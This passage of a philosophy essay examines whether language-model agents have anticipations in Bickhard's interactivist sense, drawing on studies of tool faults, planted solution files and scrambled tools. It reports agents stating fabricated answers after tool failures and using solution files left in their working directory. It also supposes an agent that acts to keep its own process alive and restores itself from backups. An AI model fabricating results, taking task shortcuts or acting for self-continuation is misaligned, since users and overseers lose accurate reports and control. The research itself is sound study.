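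The results are better when a fixed procedure decides how to use the predictions. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for shared systems, where trying an action could delete or alter somebody's data. The simulator is allowed to read from the real system but not change it. To predict the listing in the folder example, it could read the current directory, find `notes.txt`, and run short code that adds `reports` to the list. The fixed procedure simulates several complete courses of action in this way and selects one to carry out.

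With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, success on a set of airline customer-service tasks rose from 62% with one simulated course of action to 86% with sixteen to choose from. A simpler simulator, which predicted each result without looking anything up, reached 60% with sixteen. The predicted results guide the choice here because the procedure uses them to select a course of action. The anticipation then belongs to the language model, simulator and selection procedure together. The language model may still propose `mkdir reports` without any expectation about the listing.

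## What language-model agents do when a result is not the expected one

Suppose an agent runs `mkdir reports`, lists the directory and sees only `notes.txt`. If it had anticipated that the new folder would be listed, the mismatch should change something inside the agent, and probably what it does next. Researchers can therefore look for anticipations by giving agents results that ought to be unexpected.

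Neither outcome of such a test is conclusive. A system can anticipate an outcome and still not react when it doesn't occur; the pair-storing agent with two buttons would keep pressing a button after its anticipation had started to fail. An agent can also react to the words "permission denied" without having anticipated anything. A wrong result that looks normal is a better test, because the agent can catch it only by comparing it with something else.

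### Announced and silent failures

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks in areas such as travel booking and file management. In most trials, a program between the agent and its tools introduced one fault. It reported a timeout, reported that a tool no longer existed, rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed, or let the call succeed but altered the result. An altered result kept its format, but a number might be 20% to 60% off or a list might be missing an item. Another model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and excluded 226 in which the fault never occurred.

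| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| a correct result | 26.8% |
| a plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| a timeout error | 91.6% |
| an error saying the tool was missing | 91.2% |
| an error about a renamed parameter | 91.2% |

Agents noticed the three announced failures at almost the same rate, 91.3% overall, even though the failures call for different responses. This is probably because all three came with an error message, which an agent can read without having expected a different result.

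Agents also caught some of the silent failures, reporting a problem 32 percentage points more often than when the result was correct. But this didn't require anticipation. After receiving a fuel level, an agent can compare it with earlier text and notice that it exceeds the tank's capacity. People notice impossible figures in the same way, often without having anticipated any particular figure.

Kraishan also told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for silent failures barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The instruction might have helped if the models had specific expectations to compare with the results, although Kraishan tried only one wording on one family of models. The measure also misses any agent that noticed a problem and didn't mention it.

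Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with real files and databases, introduced faults in 2,100 runs, and examined the agents' final answers. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In most of the others, the agent gave no answer or said that it couldn't get the data. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a false answer. In one case, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue. The correct figure was 48,750.

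As evidence against anticipation, this result shows at most that these agents had no anticipation specific enough for the missing rows to violate. An agent that has never seen a table has little reason to anticipate how many rows it contains, and a person might also add up half a table without suspecting anything.

The two studies' findings about reasoning seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Kraishan compared three models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no reliable difference in how often they recovered. The Qwen pair showed the clearest differences. The measure of changed action is loose because it also counts agents that accept a wrong value and move on to the next step. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning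 from the same four agents, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to question a result, but a model trained to reason at length may use that reasoning mainly to plan its next step.

Reading an error message therefore differs from finding one's own anticipation false. A clearer test, which neither study included, would use an error that the agent should expect. For example, an agent might run `ls reports` before creating a folder, to check that the name is free. The message "No such file or directory" would then confirm its anticipation, and a successful listing would contradict it. An agent that responds only to error messages would treat the first result as a failure and the second as a success.

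### A solution in the working directory

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to something unexpected and useful. For each task, they put a complete solution where the agent would probably come across it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps, it was available through a command documented as returning the complete solution.

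Agents saw the file in 79% to 81% of Terminal-Bench runs and used it in 37% to 50% of all runs, or about 46% to 63% of the runs in which they saw it. In AppWorld, they saw the command in over 90% of attempts and used it in under 7%. A more explicit filename didn't increase use by one model tested on a set of software repairs. It used `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7% of runs, compared with 8.4% for `SOLUTION.sh`.

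Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents had noticed the solution and chosen not to use it because they suspected a trap or thought using it would be cheating. They had another model classify what two agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. The model found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious, and an agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. In AppWorld, one of the agents almost never mentioned the command.

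The Terminal-Bench results are less clear. In 44.6% of the runs in which gpt-oss-120b left the file unused, it mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it. It had registered the file in some sense, and its written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its choice. Other results suggest that agents simply fail to follow up on what they see. When the same model saw a solution, it used it 46% of the time with more reasoning and 18% with less. If a message appeared when the model first saw the file, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant, use rose from 37% to 53% of runs. The message might also have worked as permission, so this result doesn't entirely rule out a silent refusal.

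For interactivism, this experiment mainly tests what Bickhard calls apperception, the updating of situation knowledge. It is less about error, because an agent that anticipates a list of files and gets one with an extra file has not been wrong unless it anticipated the exact list. But a new file makes a new interaction available, and an agent that keeps its situation knowledge up to date should mark that interaction as available. These agents often didn't, or marked it in a way that had no effect on what they did.

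### Improbable results and changed actions

Researchers can use the probabilities a model gives to returned text to measure how improbable a result was for it, even if the agent says nothing. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, did this with Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks for a shop. For a result $x$ with $|x|$ tokens, they calculated

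$$S(x \mid c) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x \mid c),$$

which is high when the model finds the text improbable in context $c$. Apart from the averaging over tokens, it is the quantity that the free-energy principle calls surprise. They then compared two contexts, the tool's description alone and the description together with the whole conversation so far:

$$G(x) = S(x \mid \text{description and conversation}) - S(x \mid \text{description}).$$

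$G$ was negative for all 53 correct results, because the conversation made them easier to predict. If a result conflicts with the conversation, $G$ should be higher. Xu and colleagues replaced correct results with an error message, a false payment identifier or a false order status. They also calculated how likely the model was to call each of its 16 tools next, or to reply to the customer. The last column of the table excludes cases in which the model's next action was already almost certain.

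| Replacement | $G$ rose | Most likely next action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False payment identifier | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |
| False order status | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |

The false identifier was measurably surprising, mostly because the right one had already appeared in the conversation, but it never changed which action was most likely. The false status was hardly more surprising than the true one, yet it sometimes changed the most likely action. When it did, at that step or a later one, the new action often altered the shop's records and was never another lookup of the order.

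Researchers can therefore measure surprise that the agent doesn't act on. The usual agent loop ignores the probabilities of returned text, so a low probability has no effect by itself. A changed action isn't evidence that the model detected an error, because the model that acted on a false status was treating it as true. However, Xu and colleagues recorded only which tool the model was likely to call, so the false identifier might have changed what the model passed to the tool.

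### Checks added around the agent

When an agent doesn't compare a result with what was expected, developers can add a detector that does. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes one that learns regularities from normal runs, for example that a certain number is always positive or that a result repeats the identifier in the request. When a result breaks one of these rules, the detector attaches a note that names the rule and lists tools that might help. Across four models facing silent failures, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%.

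The gain depended on the note's list of tools. In a further test, a note without the list did no better than no note, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. This fits Bickhard's account of selection, in which registering a failure helps a system only if it has other interactions to choose from. The detector's expectations were also narrow. It caught about 46% of faults based on incidents in a real system, and only 6 of 27 that corrupted text but left it looking plausible. Kaynar and colleagues' checker had a similar limit. It reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when data were missing, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with everything the agent has received.

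In these designs, the checker has a general expectation about results, whereas other systems predict the result of a particular action. *PreAct* (2026) describes an agent for repeated computer tasks that stores a prediction of how the screen will look after each step. If the screen matches, the agent continues without consulting the language model. If it doesn't, the agent switches to slower reasoning and adds a new branch to its stored program. In *Schema* (2026), a language model writes its understanding of a game as a program, uses the program to plan, and then acts one step at a time while the surrounding software checks each prediction. A prediction fails if, for instance, the program predicts that a key will stay orange and the key turns blue. Both systems anticipate a result before acting, detect when the anticipation fails, and then behave differently.

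### Learning how unfamiliar tools behave

An agent that revises its expectations should improve at using a tool after trying it. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as `fn_x9` and no descriptions, and set them five tasks in a row. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed all five tasks in all 20 attempts. They must have used earlier results to choose later calls, because the names gave no clue to what the tools did. Most of the other models completed few or no attempts.

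Toh and colleagues then reassigned seven of the names between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every attempt and the two Gemini models completed 90%, so these agents could recover from the change. They needed many more calls, however, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rising from 81 to 152. Agents also kept calling names whose function had changed, about 2.3 times per task for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these calls are unavoidable, since an agent has to try a name to discover the change. Many of the reassigned tools also take different arguments and return an error if called in the old way, which often reveals the change.

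The agents mostly failed to work out what one change implied about the others. Suppose P used to read files, Q searched them and R deleted them, and each function has moved to the next name, with R's moving to P. An agent that wants to read a file calls P, which now deletes. R used to delete, so the agent tries R, which now searches. Q used to search, so the agent tries Q, which now reads. With seven reassigned names, this method needs at most six extra calls, but Toh and colleagues found that agents generally searched through the names instead. The failure is more understandable because the agents didn't know that the functions had moved in a ring and hadn't tried every tool before the change. Still, revising one expectation without revising those connected to it is a limited form of what Bickhard means by keeping situation knowledge up to date.

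An agent loses what it learns in one task unless something stores it for the next. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model try out its tools in a sandbox, then showed it up to three short excerpts of the recorded responses at each step of later tasks. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success on a tool-use benchmark from 41.75% to 49.75%. Training smaller models on successful runs of this kind improved their performance even without the excerpts, so a model's weights can also store the lessons. But stored experience goes out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a test in which agents with remembered workflows lost 11 to 14 points when a web interface changed, although the tasks stayed the same.

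In *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), an editor model stored the lessons by rewriting the tools' descriptions after reading records of the agent's attempts. The gains were large for simple functions. When the descriptions left out the arguments, agents kept calling the functions without any and solved none of the tasks. After the editor's revisions, success rose to 86%, compared with 95% with full documentation. The editor was GPT-5, which was also one of the agents, so the same model could work out from a record of failed calls the errors it had not corrected while making them. The gains were small in web search. In chess, where each tool suggested moves, they depended on how the tools differed. The rate at which GPT-5 picked the best tool rose from 23.5% to 40.1% when each tool suited a different stage of the game, but only from 24.9% to 29.1% when the tools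 differed in playing strength.

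## Whether language-model agents meet the interactivist conditions

An interactivist argument that a language-model agent represents its surroundings needs up to five premises:

1. The agent has indications of what its possible actions would lead to.
2. These indications vary with the situation and guide its choice of action.
3. They can be false, and the agent can register that they were.
4. Their content comes from the agent's own interactions and isn't borrowed from the people who wrote its training text.
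5. They serve a function for the agent itself.

On the architectural reading, the first two conditions are enough for representation, and the third adds error that the system can detect. The self-maintenance reading also requires the fifth. The fourth comes from Bickhard's argument against encodingism, so defenders of either reading have to address it.

The same system has to meet all the conditions. A training program may register a model's errors, a simulator may predict results, and a company may have something to lose, but it doesn't follow that the model does any of these things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have internal states about the world. In a later blog post with the same title, they ask which part of a tool-using agent has the content: the base model, a planning module, the whole arrangement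 or a loop extended over time. Interactivism suggests that the content belongs to whatever marks the outcomes, uses them to choose and receives the results, which is the whole loop if the agent consults a separate simulator.

### Indications, choice and error

Some agents meet the first two conditions, such as those that revise a drafted command after reading a prediction of its result. There is much less evidence about agents that simply write their next command.

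A more basic objection would rule out indications in any computer. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue against the theory that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and part of their argument would also apply to indications. They describe an electronic gate whose output is 5 volts only when both of its inputs are 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts stands for "true", but "or" if 5 volts stands for "false". They conclude that what a computer computes depends on an observer's labels. A critic could add that a prediction inside a computer is a prediction only for somebody who reads it that way.

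But relabelling the voltages doesn't change which command the agent sends. If one voltage pattern leads to `mkdir reports` and another to a command that creates a different directory, that is true under any labels. Bishop and Nasuto consider a similar reply from the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, and answer that somebody still has to decide which kinds of causal organisation count as the same. This is just as true of frogs, since "a state that marks an outcome and helps select an action" is a theorist's description that fits many different nervous systems. An interactivist can't use this objection against computers without also denying that frogs have indications.

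Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, doubt that a language model is the source of what it does, because a prompt starts it and it then follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path to its next output. They accept that the agent loop partly meets this objection, since the model's output becomes part of what it responds to next. What starts the process hardly matters for Bickhard's second condition. A hawk's shadow can trigger a frog's response, and the frog still chooses between jumping and staying by what it expects from each.

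Barandiaran and Almendros also say that models can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but never notice one unprompted. The second claim is too strong as a description of how recent agents behave. The agents in Kraishan's trials often questioned silently altered results without being told to check, and some agents run in software that compares every prediction with the result.

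*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that all the norms in a conversation between a person and a model are on the person's side. It concedes that this claim would need careful qualification if models could monitor and report their own internal states. The most direct evidence it cites is from Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into models' activity and measured how this affected what the models said about themselves. The models showed some awareness of their states, but it was highly unreliable.

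Interactivism doesn't require a system to describe its own states, since a frog can register a miss without being able to do so. An agent that introspects poorly may therefore still meet the third condition. Fluent introspection isn't proof that an agent meets it, because a model can learn from human text how people talk about their mistakes.

### Whether the content is borrowed

Suppose the agent predicts, before running `mkdir reports`, that the directory listing will include `reports`. It probably learned to expect this from records in which people typed `mkdir` and then saw a new folder. A printed manual also describes what `mkdir` does, but it anticipates nothing, and its sentences are about folders only because people understand them that way. The same could be true of the model and its output, although the model is more elaborate.

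This is a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Harnad imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models. They imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. The octopus can write convincingly about coconuts even though it has never encountered one.

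An agent with tools is more like an octopus that can also send a signal to open a gate on one island and receive another showing whether the gate opened. If the octopus decided when to send the signal based on what it expected to receive, it could be wrong about the gate and find out for itself, though it would still know no more about coconuts.

Bickhard can't reject the agent's prediction just because it came from other people's experience. A young frog flicking its tongue for the first time may also have an indication that none of its own interactions produced. He also can't require the agent to have understood its training text as a child understands a warning about a hot stove, because the frog started without any content. And he holds that a lion that came into existence by chance would have working kidneys, so his criterion is how a system works now.

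Once the agent uses its prediction to choose a command, the prediction is true if running the command in this directory would produce that listing. This doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word `reports`. Even if everybody forgot English, a full disk would still make the prediction false. So the prediction seems to become the agent's own when it guides action. The fourth condition then limits how much of the prediction's apparent content belongs to the agent, and is no longer a separate test of where the prediction came from.

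That limit can make the agent's content narrower than the user's. To the user, `reports` may mean the quarterly sales figures for a board meeting. If the agent only creates and lists folders, it would anticipate corresponding results for a folder called `xq7`, so none of its indications depends on sales, and that part of the meaning belongs to the user. If the agent also opens the files and predicts that their totals will match the company's database, its content includes more, because the prediction can fail if someone entered a wrong figure.

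Some predictions don't originate in human records. The agents given tools with meaningless names, such as `fn_x9`, could not have read beforehand what those tools did. They had probably learned from text that a tool might read, search or delete files, but they had to call each tool to find out which it did. People often learn to use an unfamiliar machine in the same way.

### Content from training

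Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a favourable conclusion on different grounds. They hold that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. The states of language models carry such information indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony, which lets most people think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any.

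The selection comes from training. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers, often with factual accuracy as one of the criteria. Internal states that help the model give true answers then persist because they track facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything or has a mind, and they allow that it can have content even if it makes mistakes.

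This argument has a weak point, because people can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If the people judging the answers share a mistake, training will favour it, and the states that training selects may have the function of matching the judges' opinions. Training on tool use can avoid this problem when a program checks whether the folder exists.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can be enough in limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its activity encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the encoding of a square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But the network didn't choose moves for their results. In Bickhard's terms, it differentiated game records and predicted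 how they would continue, without any indications of what its own actions would lead to.

The theories also disagree about a model with no training history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting values happen to match a fully trained model's exactly. They say its states would have no content, because nothing selected them and so nothing makes some of its outputs correct. Even brief further training could begin to change that. On the architectural reading, the accidental network could represent as well as the trained one. In the same directory with the same tools, both would pick `mkdir` if they expected the same listing, and both would respond the same way if the folder was missing.

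Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how a representation connects directly with things in the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a different theory of content may suit artificial networks better, and that the content of such networks may be partly alien, dividing the world up in ways people don't. An interactivist would expect this, since even the crow's class of heavy, sharply clicking shells has no name in English.

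### A child's development in reverse

A child acts for months before saying a word, and talks about toys and food long before discussing numbers or justice. A language model starts with text about all these topics. Barandiaran and Almendros put GPT-3's training text at about 200 billion words, which would take a person about 5,700 years to read at 200 words a minute for eight hours a day. The model may get its first tool only after this training, when a developer connects one.

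Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, discuss a theory of how infants' words become partly "ungrounded". Words first help to steer what people are doing together, as when "no!" stops somebody. Later, they depend less on this role and more on their relations to other words, so a child can use one word to explain another. A language model starts with these relations and reaches anything like the earlier stage only when it begins to act.

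Bickhard's hierarchy of knowing levels raises a problem for a language model without tools. In the hierarchy, a child must first interact with a block, and can then represent its permanence by reflecting on those interactions. Such a model can write about permanence, but it has no such interactions to reflect on, so its sentences would be about permanence only for its readers.

Tools could supply part of what is missing. An agent can list a file, open it and copy it. If somebody moves the file to another folder, the agent needs more commands to reach it, just as a child needs more steps to reach a block in a toy box. If somebody deletes the only copy, no commands can recover it. An agent that kept track of these possibilities would have something like the child's web, and what it had read about permanence could help it reflect on that web.

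Starting with text also helps an agent, because it begins with plausible guesses about almost any common command, while a child has to discover many possible interactions by trial and error. However, the agent may not act on what it knows, as Okcu and colleagues found in their maze. We would expect this if the model had learned to describe a situation separately from learning to act in it, though people also sometimes ignore what they know.

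Gregoromichelaki and Mills, who draw on Bickhard, come closest to an interactivist position on language models. In their account, words indicate opportunities for further interaction, and language models have learned many of the ways a text can continue. They reject the idea that words are empty forms until something attaches them to objects, and they find it implausible that language models only simulate conceptual abilities. They also hold that the agency and intentionality of AI systems come in degrees and depend partly on how people use and intervene in them.

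An agent can then get content of its own from conversation, as it can from other interactions. It can ask "Which folder?" because it expects the user to name one, and that expectation is wrong if the user closes the window instead. But as with conversations about dodos, this mostly tests whether the agent can anticipate other speakers. Gregoromichelaki and Mills add that current models mostly stay fixed after training, apart from adapting temporarily to the text they are given, whereas people keep learning as they act.

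### What an agent could maintain

The fifth condition matters only on the self-maintenance reading. Barandiaran and Almendros apply a similar standard from enactivism. They require an agent to produce or at least sustain itself, to have norms that arise from doing so, and to be the main source of its interactions. They conclude that language models fail the first two requirements and partly fail the third. A model isn't the product of its own activity, and the error measure that shaped it comes from outside the model.

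They call a model's behaviour "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that express people's purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps its behaviour within limits people accept. In their view, the model's intentionality derives from that of its training data. An enactivist could add that human speakers have something to lose. People on heavily moderated platforms invent substitute words to stop filters from removing their posts, whereas a model can write those words without risking anything.

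They also find it hard to say what the system would be. Anyone who claims that an agent maintains itself has to say what persists, and the candidates include the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform it, and hardware that works the same way whatever it is processing.

| What persists | What keeps it going | How the agent's predictions could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
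| A running process | power, memory and permission to run | by steering it away from commands that would crash it | completing the task usually ends the process |
| A deployment | customers, income and staff | by making the agent worth paying for | a good hammer lasts because it is useful, too |
| A set of weights | very little, once stored | by helping successful patterns survive training | later mistakes usually leave the weights unchanged |

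A running process's survival can briefly depend on its predictions. Suppose an agent is about to stop a frozen program and predicts that the command would also end its own process. If it therefore picks another command, its prediction has helped it continue. But the same agent normally stops once it finishes its task, and that isn't a failure. A salmon also dies after spawning, but only after years of relying on anticipation to stay alive, which most agent processes have never done.

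A deployment, meaning a model kept running as a service, fits better. An agent that predicts results well is more useful, and customers pay for the servers it runs on. This loop depends on other people's decisions, but that alone doesn't disqualify it. A cuckoo chick survives because its begging makes a bird of another species feed it. But the chick turns the food into its own body and begs harder when it is hungry, while a deployed agent usually works the same way whether its service is gaining or losing customers.

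A more independent agent could watch its income, take on work to pay for its servers and restore itself from a backup. It would switch activities to keep itself going, as a bacterium does and a flame can't. But people would still make and replace its chips, and Bickhard's account has no exact threshold for how much of its own upkeep a system must do, so it's unclear whether such an agent would qualify.

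A model's weights are the weakest candidate for meeting the interactivist conditions. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière require that carrying information helped a system's "persistence and/or reproduction", and training does preserve internal patterns that lead to success. Wojciech Kryszak objected in a comment that people also tune simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. On the self-maintenance reading, stored weights also resemble a rock more than a flame, because they last without being used and a failed prediction doesn't threaten them.

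Barandiaran and Almendros say that norms can arise from a self-sustaining network of habits as well as from metabolism. For example, a philosopher who tries to write a good paper is partly maintaining an identity as a philosopher. A language-model agent might do something similar if it kept notes on how to do things, relied on them and revised them when they failed. Bickhard similarly suggests that a robot could begin to acquire a stake by maintaining what it has learned.

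An agent's notes on a disk survive whether or not anyone uses them. Developers could add a rule that deletes unused notes, so that each one depended on continued use, but it would be surprising if such a small change turned mechanical mismatches into the agent's own mistakes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. He plainly has something at stake even without those notes, so better memory alone may not give an agent anything at stake.

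### Two conclusions from Bickhard

Bishop and Nasuto use Bickhard to support a much stricter view than that of Gregoromichelaki and Mills. On this stricter view, a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system's organisation, and incorrect if it doesn't. The podcast Brain Inspired summarises Bickhard's view similarly. Taken literally, this criterion gives the wrong result for an agent that correctly predicts that a command will end its own process, just as it does for the frog that catches its fly and is eaten by a heron.

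Bishop and Nasuto also argue that a system needs more than anticipation to have norms of its own. An economy or an AI system may contain a predictive model, but outsiders build and maintain it, whereas a living cell makes and repairs the parts it uses to anticipate. They cite a proof by the mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie that a system either has this kind of closure, in which it makes and repairs its own parts, completely or not at all. On this view, giving an agent more tools or memory could not gradually produce closure.

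The proof shows a gap between two mathematically defined kinds of system, but not that only one kind can have representation, or even error that matters to the system. Bishop and Nasuto need Bickhard's account of norms to reach that conclusion. Gregoromichelaki and Mills start from much of the same work but conclude that agency comes in degrees. Bishop and Nasuto also do not rule out a non-biological machine with the right physical organisation.

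### Disagreements about facts and about the theory

New findings could change some of these positions without anyone having to change theories.

| Position | View of language models or computation | Findings that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | some internal states of language models are about the world | training selected those states for something else, such as people's approval |
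| Barandiaran and Almendros | language models are not autonomous agents | a model sustains itself, and its norms arise from doing so |
| Gregoromichelaki and Mills | AI agency and intentionality come in degrees | models learn much more, or much less, from their interactions than they do now |
| Bishop and Nasuto | computation alone can't give a system norms of its own | none about computation alone, though a self-producing machine could have such norms |

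If two interactivists had a complete record of what happened inside the agent while it created the `reports` folder, they could settle whether it expected the listing before it acted, whether that expectation affected its choice, and whether a missing folder would have registered as a failure. They could also trace what kept the process running and whether the agent contributed to it. But if the agent had expected the folder and found it missing, they could still disagree about whether it had made a mistake of its own, because they have different views of what a mistake is. One might say that a failed expectation used to choose an action is enough, and the other that nothing had gone wrong for the agent because it had nothing to lose.
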